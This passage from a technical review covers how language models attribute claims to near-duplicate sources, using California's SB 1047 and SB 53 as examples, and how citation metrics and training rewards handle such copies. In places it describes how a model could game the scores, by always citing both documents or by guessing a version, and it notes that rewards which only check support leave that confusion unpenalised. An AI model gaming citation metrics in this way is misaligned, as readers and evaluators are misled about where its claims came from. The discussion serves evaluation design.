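Suppose the key lists one passage and the model cites that passage and a copy of it. Precision is 1/2, recall is 1, and F1 is 0.67. Counting the copy as correct raises F1 to 1. If the key instead lists both copies and the model cites only one, precision is 1, recall is 1/2, and F1 is again 0.67, even though the reader can check the answer from that one citation.

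The penalty for citing just one copy affected the rankings more. When Yuan and colleagues gave credit for copies, 11.4% of pairwise rankings among 65 competitive systems reversed. GPT-4.1 stayed first, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 9th to 19th and a specially trained Qwen model rose from 20th to 4th. The original scoring had favored systems that cited many passages, because they were more likely to cite every copy listed in the answer key.

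This audit is only indirect evidence about near-duplicate documents, because the copies in MMLongBench-Doc are elsewhere in the same PDF. Citing page 34 of a report instead of page 7 still credits the right source. But the scoring problem is the same when the copy is in another document that would serve the reader equally well.

Entailment measures can also penalize a copy when a model cites it alongside the original. Qian, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models*, object that ALCE can label two references with the same information as irrelevant. ALCE's formula prevents this when each copy supports the whole sentence, but not when the sentence also needs another source. Take the sentence "Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 and signed SB 53 in 2025", with citations to two copies of an article on the veto and one article on the signing. Neither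 copy supports the whole sentence by itself, and removing either one leaves the sentence fully supported, so ALCE labels both irrelevant, even though removing both would leave the veto unsupported.

Qian and colleagues instead count a citation as relevant if it supports the sentence on its own, or if other citations support the sentence only when it is added. This rule raised the precision of the same GPT-3.5 answers to one set of questions from 51.9% to 67.6%. In the CheckThat! contest, by contrast, a cited sentence gets a precision of 1 only if every citation in it is necessary, according to *SourceMinds at CheckThat! 2026* (Hasan, Anik and colleagues, 2026). The table shows the results under each rule.

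| Citations for one sentence | ALCE | Qian and colleagues | CheckThat! 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies, each supporting the whole sentence | 2 of 2 relevant | 2 of 2 relevant | 0 |
| Two copies supporting half, another article supporting the rest | 1 of 3 relevant | 3 of 3 relevant | 0 |

The best rule depends on what readers want from the citations. A doctor may value a second, independent source for a dosage, but a second copy of the same news agency report adds nothing. None of the three rules distinguishes these cases. The CheckThat! score also includes coverage, the share of the supplied web pages that the article cites at least once. A system therefore loses precision if it cites two copies in one sentence, but can get full credit for both by giving each its own sentence.

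### Necessary, used, or read

Some tests avoid answer keys by hiding a passage and checking whether the model's answer changes. Yuan and colleagues point out that people use such tests to answer three separate questions:

- Is this passage necessary? Hide the passage and see whether the answer changes.
- Does the answer depend on the fact? Hide every member of E(u) and see whether the answer changes.
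- Which passage did the model read? Hiding passages can't settle this when several contain the fact, for the reason given earlier in the case of Newsom's veto message and the press release on SB 53.

The first two questions often have different answers. Yuan and colleagues found that 41–56% of correct answers stayed correct when they hid only the marked passage but became wrong when they hid every copy. For example, GPT-6.1 Sol answered 32 questions correctly from sets of six pages that included a copy. It answered 30 correctly without the marked passage, but only 17 without any of the copies.

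Each model's result is based on only 25 to 32 questions, chosen because they had copies. For two of the models, too many answers also survived in a check on facts that seemed to have no copy, often because the researchers had missed a place where the fact was still visible. The 41–56% figure is therefore probably too low, since it excludes answers that survive both kinds of hiding.

Confusing whether a passage was needed with whether it was used can lead a system to withhold correct answers. Some systems hide the passage they cited and withhold the answer if hiding the passage doesn't change it. If the cited passage were always the marked one, such a system would withhold 86% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's correct answers to questions with copies, compared with 16% for the other questions.

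A more elaborate method, ContextCite, repeatedly removes random parts of the context and estimates how much each part contributed to the answer. It divided the credit among the copies. The marked passage scored about a third of what marked passages scored when there was no copy, so a passage could look unimportant only because another one repeated it.

Benchmarks that use hiding to build their answer keys also tend to lose questions whose evidence has a copy. Yuan and colleagues found that DocAttriBench kept 68% of the single-page questions without a copy and 37% of those with one. This makes it more likely that CiteVQA lost such questions too, but the team has not yet audited it.

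### When a copy is as good as the original

Whether a near-duplicate is an acceptable source depends on the question. Newsom's SB 1047 veto message and the press release give the same number for how many leading AI companies he said California had, so either can support an answer about that number. But an answer about what he wrote when he vetoed the bill should cite the veto message.

Equivalent evidence sets can cover both cases if the fact unit includes the source. For the fact "Newsom put the number at 32", E(u) contains both documents. For "Newsom put the number at 32 in his veto message", E(u) contains only the veto message and faithful copies of it. Yuan and colleagues did not need this refinement because their questions were about the content of documents rather than its source.

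Questions about who said something first usually have one right source. A plagiarized copy of a New York Times feature on whales is good evidence about whales, but not about who did the reporting. A reprint of an official statement can prove what the statement contained, but not when it first appeared.

Questions about the law in force also have one right text, although several websites may host it. Citing SB 1047, which was vetoed, for what California law says about CalCompute would be wrong even if every word matched. A faithful copy of the signed text on a law firm's website would be fine for most readers, but a court may insist on the official copy. We therefore have to decide what counts as the same source before scoring citations, and the answer can differ between two questions about the same passage.

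### A test for source confusion

A test for source confusion should record which of two similar documents a model cites, without penalizing it when either would do. It could work as follows:

1. Collect pairs of near-duplicates, such as two versions of a manual or a vetoed bill and its successor. Count exact copies of one text as a single source, unless the question is about the publisher.
2. Mark the distinguishing passages and the passages that both documents share. A person has to check the marks, because text searches miss facts that a document repeats in other words or in a chart.
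3. Write questions from these passages, and make each document in a pair the right source equally often.
4. Give the model both documents and a few unrelated ones in random order, each with its title, date and publisher. The right document is then always available, so a failed search can't explain a wrong citation.

The questions should be of three kinds. The examples use the California bills.

| Kind of question | Example | Right source |
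|---|---|---|
| Answer in one document | Must developers be able to carry out a full shutdown? | SB 1047 |
| Answer in both, question specifies one | What computing cluster does the bill with the shutdown duty provide for? | SB 1047 |
| Answer in both, question specifies neither (control) | What is CalCompute? | Either |

The question that specifies one bill identifies it by a passage the other bill lacks, then asks about a passage they share. A model can find the answer in either bill, but only the specified bill is the correct citation. The controls test whether a model can find and cite a suitable document at all.

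Each answer then goes under one of five headings:

- the right source alone
- the near-duplicate alone
- both documents
- an unrelated or invented source
- no source, because the model declines to choose

An answer that cites any unrelated document goes under the unrelated heading, even if it also cites the right one.

*DataDignity* (2026), which tests methods for tracing a model's answers to training documents, provides a precedent for part of this design. It includes "anti-documents", which keep the topic, names, style and much of the wording of an original but omit or alter the facts needed to answer the question. A method that looks only for similar text will pick them by mistake. Anti-documents would suit questions whose answer is in only one document, but not questions whose answer is in both, because then the wrong document must also contain the fact.

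The numbers in the next table are invented, and each column covers 100 questions. In this example, the answers contain no errors except in their citations. The entailment check makes no mistakes, and it receives only the short claim, such as "the bill provides for CalCompute".

| Outcome (invented numbers) | Model A, answer in one document | Model A, question specifies one of two | Model B, question specifies one of two |
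|---|---|---|---|
| Right source | 84 | 58 | 80 |
| Near-duplicate | 10 | 32 | 8 |
| Both | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| Unrelated source | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Declines to choose | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| Passes the entailment check | 87 | 96 | 88 |

When only one document contains the answer, the check fails all ten of Model A's citations to the near-duplicate. It would also fail ten citations to unrelated pages, so the score of 87 doesn't show whether the model confuses similar sources or cites irrelevant ones. When both documents contain the answer, Model A wrongly cites the near-duplicate 32 times, and the check passes all 32 citations because the answer is there. Its score therefore rises from 87 to 96 even though it confuses the sources about three times as often.

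The entailment score also ranks the models in the wrong order. Model A gets 96 and Model B gets 88, although Model B cites the right source far more often. Part of the difference comes from the ten questions on which Model B declined to choose, since ALCE gives an uncited sentence a recall of 0. If both models cite a suitable document for 97 of the 100 controls, we know that Model A's errors come from choosing between the documents rather than from a general inability to cite.

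Even the count of right sources overstates Model A's ability, because picking one document of each pair at random would be right half the time. If Model A guesses whenever it can't tell the documents apart, its 32 wrong choices imply about 32 correct guesses. It would then have identified the source in only about 26 of the 100 cases (58 − 32), compared with 72 for Model B (80 − 8). This correction also works for a model that always prefers the more famous document, since each document in a pair is the right source equally often.

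Answers that cite both documents need their own category, because a model could otherwise game the score by always citing both. Under ALCE's rules, it would get perfect recall and precision whenever both documents contained the claim. Citing both is harmless on the controls, but when the question specifies one bill, it leaves the reader to work out which one is meant.

An entailment check could catch the 32 errors if the claim named the bill and the passage included its title and date. But the testers must already know which source is right to write such claims, and they could then simply compare the citation with the answer key. The entailment check is still useful for checking whether the cited document supports the rest of the answer.

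With 100 questions, a confusion rate of 32% has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. The real uncertainty would be larger if many questions came from the same pair of sources, because a model that mixes up two bills once will probably do so again. Fifty pairs with two questions each would therefore give a more precise estimate than two pairs with fifty questions each.

In a second run, the evaluator could remove the titles and dates and ask, "Does this sentence come from the 2024 bill or the 2025 bill?" If the sentence is in both documents and nothing else in them reveals their dates, the model should decline to answer. A model that names a bill anyway is guessing or relying on memory, and a correct guess should get no credit.

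## Checking the source while the answer is being written

A model that chooses a citation after composing a sentence can pick any document that fits. A system can prevent this by selecting exact passages and recording where each came from before the model writes.

Guan (2026), in *Attributable by Construction*, compares two systems that work this way when summarizing several news articles about one event. The older one, which Slobodkin and colleagues published in 2024, selects passages, writes sentences from them and reuses the passages as citations. Guan's system, CAMS, adds a step that links passages from different articles:

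1. A model splits each article into single claims and copies the exact words that support each claim.
2. Software finds the copied words in the article and records their position. The model never reports positions itself, because models miscount them.
3. The system groups claims that state the same fact and keeps the positions of all of them.
4. A model writes the summary from selected groups and ends each sentence with the groups' identifiers.
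5. Software replaces the identifiers with the recorded positions. Another model checks that the passages support each sentence, and the system repairs or drops sentences that fail.

In one example, three articles reported in different words that the US Food and Drug Administration had classified a drug recall as Class I, the most severe category. CAMS wrote one sentence and cited all three. The passage-first system has no record that the three passages state the same fact, so it is more likely to leave some of them out of the citation.

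Guan tested both systems on 450 statements that people had traced to at least two articles. CAMS found 64% of the supporting sources, compared with 38% for the passage-first method. Its citations were also more precise (75% against 61%), so it didn't find more sources just by citing more. Without the grouping step, CAMS found only 31%.

Choosing sources before writing had a smaller effect on accuracy. In a version of CAMS that added citations afterwards, precision fell from 84% to 79%, but 11% of sentences had no citation.

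The articles were similar but not deliberate near-duplicates, and the test scored finding every source rather than choosing the right one. A second experiment came closer to testing source confusion because it used articles that disagreed. CAMS reported both sides in 61% of the conflicts, compared with 22% for the passage-first method, and credited each side to its source with 73% accuracy.

CAMS guarantees that every sentence leads to a real passage, however badly the models perform, but not that the passage supports the sentence. About 4% of the copied quotes matched the wrong occurrence of the same words. In 12% of claims, the model supplied a wrong name, time or place when it rewrote the claim to make sense on its own. That error is especially harmful with near-duplicates, because names and dates are often what distinguishes them.

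The method costs about eight times as much as a single model request, but people needed only 9 seconds to check each claim, compared with 31 seconds when the system cited whole passages.

### What providers' citation features guarantee

Developers don't have to build all of this themselves. Simon Willison, a software developer, describes a pattern called Deterministic Quoting, in which software copies quotations from the source so that the model can't reword them. Anthropic now offers something similar. According to its *Citations* page as of November 2026, software splits the supplied documents into sentences, the model indicates which ones it is citing, and the software returns their exact text.

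The large providers return different information with a citation:

| Feature | How it identifies the source | Quoted passage |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, supplied documents | Document number, title and position in the document | Yes |
| OpenAI, web search | Web address and title, linked to a place in the answer | Not among the listed fields |
| Google, Gemini with web search | Web address and title, linked to a stretch of the answer | Not among the listed fields |

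The May 2026 version of Anthropic's *Citations* said that citations are "guaranteed to contain valid pointers to the provided documents". The November version no longer has that sentence, but an Anthropic tutorial also says that the feature won't cite documents or locations that weren't provided. This rules out invented sources but not source confusion, because a pointer to SB 53, the California AI law, is valid even if the model took the claim from SB 1047, the vetoed bill. Anthropic also doesn't guarantee that every claim gets a citation.

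Developers can also supply a title and a "context" field, which the model reads but can't cite. A note in the context field, such as "vetoed, never became law", might help the model choose the right bill, but the passage shown to the user wouldn't include it.

OpenAI provides a list of every web address the model consulted, which is often longer than the list of citations. If an answer cites a Yahoo copy of a newspaper article and the newspaper's own page is on the longer list, a program could find the original and compare the two.

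### Checking a quotation against every candidate

CAMS searches for a quotation only in the document from which the model copied it. To detect source confusion, software has to search the near-duplicates too. A basic check has six steps:

1. Normalize the quotation and the documents by making capitals, spaces and quotation marks uniform. Keep digits and decimal points, because dropping the point would turn version 2.1 into 21.
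2. Search for the exact string in every candidate.
3. If no candidate contains it, report this and show the closest passage with the differences marked.
4. If exactly one contains it, name that document.
5. If several contain it, compare them to find the nearest distinguishing passages. Then check whether the user or the model's notes supplied any of those words, and name a single source if they do.
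6. If several candidates still fit, name them all when the question is about the content. When the question is about who wrote the words or which version they come from, report that the words don't settle it.

The May and November versions of Anthropic's page make a good test. Both give two reasons why citations cause "a slight increase in input tokens", in sentences that are identical except that the May version introduces the reasons with "due to" and the November version with "because of".

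| Quotation to check | In the May version? | In the November version? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "tokens due to system prompt additions" | Yes | No | May version |
| "tokens because of system prompt additions" | No | Yes | November version |
| "a slight increase in input tokens" | Yes | Yes | The words don't settle the version |
| "a small increase in input tokens" | No | No | Not found; show the closest passage |

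The third quotation is the same in both versions, but the words after it differ and would identify the source. A system could look for those words in the passage the model retrieved, or ask the user for a longer quotation. If it can't get them, it should say that the sentence appears in both versions.

The same check shows that "guaranteed to contain valid pointers" appears only in the May version. An answer that quoted it as Anthropic's current wording would cite the right company and page but the wrong version.

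A single match shows only that no other document in the searched collection contains the same words. If the collection includes a copy of the original article but not the original, the check will identify the copy as the source. Exact search also can't trace a paraphrase, so a system should keep the original quotation beside any claim the model has reworded.

### Finding near-duplicates in a large collection

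The check needs a list of candidates, which is impractical to compile by hand for a large collection. A million documents form about 500 billion pairs, too many to compare directly. The usual solution is MinHash, which *Byte-Exact Deduplication in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Schelpe, 2026) traces to work by Broder in 1997.

MinHash starts by cutting each text into overlapping sequences, called shingles. With three-word shingles, "a slight increase in input tokens" becomes "a slight increase", "slight increase in", "increase in input" and "in input tokens". The similarity of two texts with shingle sets A and B is their Jaccard overlap:

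J(A, B) = number of shingles in both / number of shingles in either

The last 14 words of Anthropic's sentence about cost contain 12 shingles in each version. The two changed words affect four of them, so the versions share eight. Together the versions have 16 distinct shingles, so J is 8/16, or 0.5.

Software estimates J without comparing the full sets by using a hash function, a formula that gives each shingle a random-looking number. For each text, it keeps only the smallest number. Every shingle in the two sets combined is equally likely to have the smallest number overall. The two texts' smallest numbers match if that shingle is in both texts and differ otherwise, so the chance of a match is J.

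Software repeats this with, say, 100 hash functions and counts the matches. For the two versions of the sentence, it should find about 50 matches, give or take 5. Each text's 100 numbers are its signature, which takes up the same space whether the text is a paragraph or a book.

Comparing every pair of signatures would still take too long, so the software splits each signature into bands, such as 20 bands of five numbers. It compares two documents only if all five numbers match in at least one band. The chance of this is

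1 − (1 − J⁵)²⁰

The software compares more than 99.9% of pairs with a similarity of 0.8 and about 5% of pairs with a similarity of 0.3, so it skips most unrelated pairs.

Whole-document similarity misses a short text inside a long one. The Future of Life Institute's press release reprints in full the demand from its superintelligence statement, but has so much other text that the Jaccard similarity between the two could be close to zero. To find such cases, software can run MinHash on short chunks, or divide the number of shared shingles by the number in the shorter text.

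MinHash also gives little weight to the differences that matter for attribution. If one word changes in a 500-word passage, at most three of its 498 three-word shingles change, and J stays near 0.99 whether the change fixes a typo or alters the maximum fine. A high score is a good reason to compare two documents closely, but it doesn't show that one can be cited in place of the other.

### Checks after writing

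Other systems let the model write an answer and then correct its citations. Qian, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *VeriCite*, describe a method with three stages:

1. The model answers from all the retrieved passages, with citations. An entailment check removes sentences that the cited passages don't support.
2. The model answers again from each useful passage separately. The check removes unsupported sentences, and software labels the rest with that passage's number.
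3. The model combines the sentences from both stages into a final answer and reuses their citations.

The researchers tested five open models on four sets of questions. On average, citation F1 was 6 to 12 points higher than when the same model simply cited as it wrote. For Llama 3 8B on ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions, removing the entailment check lowered citation F1 from 77.7 to 68.9 but barely changed the accuracy of the answers.

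Qian and colleagues proposed a simpler method, generate-then-refine, in the same 2024 paper as their rule for relevant citations. A second model, the refiner, reads each finished sentence and the retrieved passages and outputs only the numbers of the passages to cite. The refiner can't change the text, so it can't introduce or fix factual errors. ALCE's citation F1 rose for every model tested, by 0.7 to 27 points. Most of the gain came from removing bad citations, and recall often fell slightly.

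Like entailment checks, both methods cannot tell which of two supporting sources a sentence came from, so they can leave a citation to SB 53 on a sentence about CalCompute that the model took from SB 1047. In generate-then-refine, the refiner's training data has the same flaw. Software created the correct answers for training by trying every combination of passages for each sentence and using an entailment model to identify which ones supported it, so a citation to either bill would have counted as correct.

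The researchers worried that the refiner had merely learned the entailment model's preferences, so they scored some of the answers again with GPT-3.5. These scores also improved, which helps rule out the quirks of one checking model as the cause. But they asked GPT-3.5 whether the cited passages supported the sentence, so it could also miss a citation to a near-duplicate of the right source.

VeriCite's second stage offers some protection because a model given only one retrieved passage can't confuse it with another. If both bills support a sentence, that stage can produce two versions of it, each with its own citation. The final stage may then merge them and cite both bills. If the question was only about the vetoed bill, an entity check for the bill number could catch the extra citation.

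When near-duplicates disagree, a check can help by looking for contradictions as well as support. In *ETRACER*, Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a system that marks both kinds of evidence sentence by sentence. In a study with 30 people, users found 51.9% of contradictions with these marks, 27.9% with only document-level citations, and 23.4% when only the supporting sentences were marked.

If a model has read both a draft of SB 53 and the signed law, such marks could show that one supports a claim of a $10 million fine and the other contradicts it, but not which text is the law. Annotators wrote about 97% of the contradictions in the system's dataset, so the marks may work less well on naturally occurring ones.

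### Letting a database write the reference

A model that has found the right paper can still get the reference wrong when it copies out the authors, title and year. Szeider (2026), in *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations*, removes this step. The model searches DBLP, a database of computer science publications, and selects a record by its identifier. Software then copies the record into the bibliography file without passing it through the model.

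Szeider tested this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 104 vague references, such as "Grassi's paper on computer virus from 2025". The table shows the average results of three runs.

| Result | Web search, model writes | Database search, model writes | Database search, database writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right paper, perfect record | 28.2% | 47.1% | 82.7% |
| Right paper, incomplete record | 16.4% | 36.5% | 0% |
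| Right paper, false details | 6.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Wrong paper | 18.6% | 15.1% | 15.7% |
| Not found | 30.1% | 1.3% | 1.6% |

With web search, the model sometimes "corrected" unfamiliar names, turning Ma'mon Abu Hammad into Manal Abu Hammad. Copying records directly from the database eliminated such errors, but the model still chose the wrong paper about as often as before. Szeider attributes the wrong choices to ambiguous requests such as "Chaki ieee25", which can match several papers.

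Web search returned nothing for 30% of the requests, which makes the wrong-paper rates look closer than they are. Of the references each system returned, about 27% were to the wrong paper with web search, compared with 16% when the database wrote the record. So the database probably also helped choose the right paper, though some of the requests that web search missed may have been easy.

The test nearly measures source confusion, but Szeider doesn't report how closely the wrong papers resembled the right ones. An error-free record can also make a wrong choice of paper harder to notice, because every detail in it will pass a check. For ambiguous requests, Szeider recommends showing the matching papers and letting the user choose. This would be particularly useful when a preprint and a published article have the same title and authors.

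### Removing duplicates without losing their sources

Many developers remove duplicates before a model reads them. This saves storage and leaves room in the context for other passages. The benefit depends on the collection. Schelpe, whose company makes a tool for removing duplicates, found that removing identical chunks reduced the text by only 0.16% in a standard research collection of 22.2 million passages. It reduced the text by 24% in a small collection built from Wikipedia revisions, versions of research papers, and questions and answers from Stack Exchange.

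In another of Schelpe's tests, removing identical chunks cut the retrieved text by 72%. After people reviewed the differences that a panel of models had flagged, the estimated share of materially changed answers was below 5% for all four models tested. Schelpe calls exact removal lossless, which is true of the text. But if two bills contain an identical chunk and the software keeps one copy with one label, it loses the record that the other bill contained the chunk. The test compared answers, not citations, so it wouldn't have detected this loss.

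Approximate methods remove more. In *Cross-Attention Calibrated Deduplication for Retrieval-Augmented Generation System*, Le Huy, Nguyen and Dang (2026) compared five filters on 2,067 passages, which they split into chunks in 18 ways.

| Filter | What it treats as a duplicate | Chunks removed |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Same text, ignoring capitals and spacing | 0.63% |
| MinHash | Estimated shingle overlap above 0.8 | 0.86% |
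| Names | Same set of named people, places and so on | 6.37% |
| Embeddings | Cosine similarity above 0.8 | 8.40% |
| The researchers' method | Most of the closest chunks, compared in detail by a model, count as duplicates | 9.75% |

Their filtering method reduced storage by about 11% but didn't improve search, which found 70.0% of the relevant text with the filter and 71.4% without it. They didn't measure how many of the removed chunks were true duplicates.

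When a filter removes near-duplicate sources, the order in which documents arrive can matter as much as the similarity threshold. The filter compares each new chunk with the ones already stored and discards the new one if it is too similar. Suppose a developer adds a draft of SB 53 with a $10 million fine, and later the signed law with a $1 million fine. If the surrounding text is the same, the filter can keep the draft and discard the law. The model will then report the wrong fine and cite the draft, because it has no other version.

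CAMS reduces this risk by merging two claims only if an entailment check finds that each supports the other. For example, "30 killed" and "47 killed" have similar embeddings, but neither supports the other. Adding the check raised the share of correct pairings from 71% to 90%. However, the small entailment models that Abbas and colleagues tested often missed wrong numbers, so it would be sensible to compare figures and dates directly as well.

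When CAMS does merge claims, it keeps the location of every one. The same idea would work for stored chunks if the software also kept each document's version, date and legal status. A record for the shared CalCompute passage could look like this:

| Stored once | Location | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage describing CalCompute's aims | SB 1047, text passed by both houses | 29 September 2024 | Vetoed |
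| (same passage) | SB 53, text as signed | 29 September 2025 | Law |

The software should merge only identical parts and store the differing parts separately, each with its own source. A metadata filter would then have to check every location in a record, so that a search for current law finds the passage under SB 53 and gives the model only that label. Without a filter, the model should receive both labels. Two labels use a few more words of context than one, but far fewer than a second copy of the passage.

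## Training models to attribute faithfully

A model that attributes faithfully names the document it read, including the version and date, and quotes it exactly. When its evidence fits several sources, it reports that. For example, if asked about fines under California's frontier AI law, it would answer that SB 53, as signed on 29 September 2025, sets a maximum of $1 million. If SB 1047 and SB 53 both contain the same sentence about CalCompute, and a user asks which bill the sentence comes from, the model would name both.

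Software can already guarantee exact quotation while a model is answering. Training a model to cite the right source is harder because trainers can't see which document a claim came from. Instead, they reward something they can measure, usually whether the cited text supports the claim. A near-duplicate of the right source often supports the claim too, so most of these rewards can't teach a model to choose the right one.

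### Learning from cited answers

The simplest method is supervised training. Trainers collect questions, documents and finished answers with citations, then adjust the model to make it more likely to write those answers. This teaches the form of a citation very effectively. *SelfCite* (Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares versions of Llama 3.1 8B on a benchmark in which GPT-4o judges whether the cited sentences support each statement. With one worked example in the prompt, the model had a citation F1 of 19.7 out of 100. A version that other researchers had trained on about 45,000 cited answers scored 72.0, compared with 65.6 for GPT-4o.

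The trained model's citations can only be as precise as those in its examples. An automated pipeline wrote the citations in those 45,000 answers, a common choice because human annotation is slow and expensive. If such a pipeline accepts any supporting passage, as the software behind generate-then-refine did, the model will learn to treat two similar bills as interchangeable sources.

### Rewarding supported citations

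In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and a program scores them. A popular version called GRPO has the model attempt each question several times and compares the attempts:

advantage = (reward of this attempt − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If every attempt earns the same reward, the model learns nothing from that question.

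Rewarding only correct answers doesn't seem to improve citations. Khan and Bhuyan used planted words to test three search agents trained this way, and the agents' citations moved at rates between 1.6 percentage points below and 4.3 points above the original model's. The study would probably have detected a change of seven points or more, so a small benefit remains possible. The researchers also turned off the agents' search, which could have hidden a benefit that appears only when an agent chooses what to read.

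Newer methods therefore add a reward for the citations themselves. *DR Tulu* (2025), which trains agents to write research reports, splits each answer into claims and has a second model rate how well the cited snippets support each one: 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial and 0 for none. The judge also rates whether the snippets are relevant, and software checks that each cited identifier exists. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) uses a similar judge and combines two scores:

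citation reward = 0.6 × F1 + 0.4 × format

The instructions to its judge are lenient about details. A statement counts as fully supported if "most information" in it comes from the snippet, and as partially supported if a small portion contradicts the snippet. An answer that describes SB 53 correctly except for giving the draft's $10 million fine could earn partial or even full credit with a citation to the signed law, although the wrong fine shows that the model confused the two versions.

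*Chaining the Evidence* (2026) gives credit for evidence only when the final answer is correct:

reward = (1 − α) × answer + α × answer × evidence

The answer score is 0 or 1, and α sets how much the evidence counts. With an α of 0.3, for example, a wrong answer earns nothing, however well the agent supports it. A correct answer earns between 0.7 and 1, even if the agent cites the wrong source.

A stricter judge wouldn't fix the main problem if it still checked only whether the cited source supports the sentence. Suppose a model answers a question about SB 1047's computing cluster eight times, citing SB 1047 in four answers and SB 53 in the other four. Both bills support the sentence, so the judge gives all eight answers the same reward. Every advantage is then zero, and these answers don't change how the model chooses between the bills.

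### How SelfCite scores a citation

SelfCite needs no judge during training. It uses the model's own probabilities to measure whether a statement depends on the sentences cited for it. Let *r* be the statement, *C* the whole context and *E* the cited sentences. The reward has two parts:

drop = log p(r | C) − log p(r | C without E)

hold = log p(r | E) − log p(r | C)

The drop is large if the statement becomes much less likely when the software removes the cited sentences. The hold is close to zero if those sentences alone make the statement about as likely as the whole context does, and strongly negative if they don't. Adding the two cancels a term:

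reward = log p(r | E) − log p(r | C without E)

Chuang and colleagues first used the reward without training the model. For each statement, the model proposed ten citations, about five of them distinct on average, and the software kept the one with the highest reward. They then trained the model on 2,000 document-question pairs to prefer answers with the selected citations over its original answers.

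| Method | Citation F1 |
|---|---|
| Supervised model, as rerun by Chuang and colleagues | 73.8 |
| Choosing the best of ten citations | 77.5 |
| Training on those choices | 77.9 |
| Training, then choosing the best of ten | 79.1 |

Answer accuracy barely changed (69.6 before training and 69.8 after). The benchmark's judge, GPT-4o, played no part in the reward, so the gain reflects more than the model learning to score well with the grader used in training. It doesn't show that the model got better at choosing between near-duplicates, because GPT-4o also checks only whether the cited source supports the claim.

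### The same sentence in two bills

The removal test is weak when the context contains two copies of the evidence, as Yuan and colleagues showed for repeated facts in long documents. SelfCite's reward has the same weakness. Suppose a user asks what computing cluster the bill with the shutdown duty provides for. The right source is SB 1047, but the context also contains SB 53, which describes the same cluster. The model writes "The bill provides for CalCompute, a public computing cluster."

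This example uses invented numbers and natural logarithms. The probability of that sentence is 0.90 when the context contains both bills' CalCompute passages, 0.85 when it contains only one, and 0.02 when it contains neither.

| Cited passage | Drop | Hold | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (right) | 0.06 | −0.06 | 0 |
| SB 53 (wrong) | 0.06 | −0.06 | 0 |
| Both bills | 3.81 | 0 | 3.81 |
| An unrelated passage | 0 | −3.81 | −3.81 |

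Removing either the SB 1047 passage or the SB 53 passage changes little because the other remains, so the reward doesn't distinguish the right bill from the wrong one. It steers the model away from unrelated passages, but it is highest for citing both bills, even though the question was about only one. Without SB 53 in the context, citing SB 1047 would have earned 3.75, so adding the near-duplicate eliminates the reward for a correct citation.

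In practice, the probabilities would rarely be equal. If the sentence were slightly more likely given SB 53, perhaps because the model's wording happened to be closer to that bill's, the reward would favor SB 53. Similar wording is some evidence of where a sentence came from, but it doesn't show which bill the user asked about.

None of these studies tested SelfCite on near-duplicates, but Abbas and colleagues have related evidence. They calculated scores like the drop and the hold for claims whose origin they knew, then checked how often each score correctly identified whether a claim came from memory or from the passages. Averaged over six models, the necessity score was right 59% of the time and the sufficiency score 67%, compared with 50% for guessing. They attribute these results to the model often being able to produce the same value from another passage or from memory when one passage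 is removed. Because their test compares memory with context, it is only indirect evidence about how well the scores distinguish between two documents.

### Restoring the signal

One way to make the reward informative is to ask about passages that differ between the sources. If the question is whether developers must be able to carry out a full shutdown, only SB 1047 contains the answer. If the model's sentence has a probability of 0.90 with that clause and 0.02 without it, citing SB 1047 gives a reward of 3.81 and citing SB 53 gives −3.81. Citing both also gives 3.81, so the training would need a penalty for each unnecessary citation.

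Even with that penalty, a model could learn to find the shutdown clause without learning to distinguish the two bills when it writes about something they share. Trainers would also need questions that specify one bill and ask about a passage found in both, as in the test for source confusion. Only a reward based on the known correct source can help with those questions.

Choi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *ATTRICITE*, used such a reward for research papers. They took passages from published papers, removed the citation, and had a small model search a scholarly index for the missing paper. The model earned 1 for selecting the paper the author had cited and 0 for any other, however similar. After training on only 350 passages, the model found the right paper for 59.8% of the test passages, up from 49.4%. It also improved from 42.9% to 54.1% in biomedicine, a field it hadn't trained on.

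Most of the improvement came from better searching. After training, the right paper appeared in the search results for 68.1% of passages, up from 58.6%. When it did, the model selected it 87.7% of the time, up from 84.2%. If only the searching had improved, accuracy would have risen to about 57.4%, so better selection accounts for roughly a quarter of the gain. Selection is the part of the task closest to source confusion. The competing papers often used similar terms, but probably few of them were near-duplicates.

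The reward also doesn't train a model to cite the right version. When identifiers don't match, the software compares titles, so a preprint and the published article can count as the same paper. This is sensible for finding a paper, but a model that read a result in the preprint and cited a published version that lacks it would still earn full credit.

Using near-duplicates as wrong options would make choosing the right source harder. *DataDignity* does this with altered "anti-documents" in a test of tracing methods, whereas Luo and colleagues kept near-duplicates out of their test of reading. Adding them to citation training is still a proposal. An experiment by Chuang and colleagues suggests why the wrong options need to be realistic. When they trained a model to prefer the original citations over randomly moved ones, citation F1 fell from 64.1 to 41.6 on one set of questions. They explain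 that random shifts don't resemble the mistakes a model actually makes. Near-duplicates do resemble those mistakes, which makes them promising wrong options, though the experiment doesn't show that they would work.

Khan and Bhuyan propose using their planted-words test as a penalty during training. Software would run the test on the model's answers and lower the reward whenever a citation changed. This needs no judge or list of correct sources, but they haven't tried it. A trainer could adapt the idea by adding a whole near-duplicate instead of a few words. The penalty would then be fair only if the question specified the original document, because otherwise the model might use the copy on the second run and cite it faithfully.

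The remaining proposal is a penalty for naming the wrong version. Suppose the right version earns 1, the wrong one loses *w*, and saying that the evidence doesn't settle the version earns 0. A model that is right with probability *p* gains on average by naming a version only if

p > w / (1 + w)

Without a penalty for wrong answers, a model always scores better by guessing than by admitting uncertainty. When the evidence can't separate two versions, *p*, the chance that a guess is right, is one half, so the penalty has to be greater than 1 before admitting uncertainty becomes the better choice. With a penalty of 3, the model should name a version only when it is more than 75% sure. Trainers would still have to include questions that the evidence can settle, and give no credit for answering "it could be either" to those questions.

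### Linking facts to documents in memory

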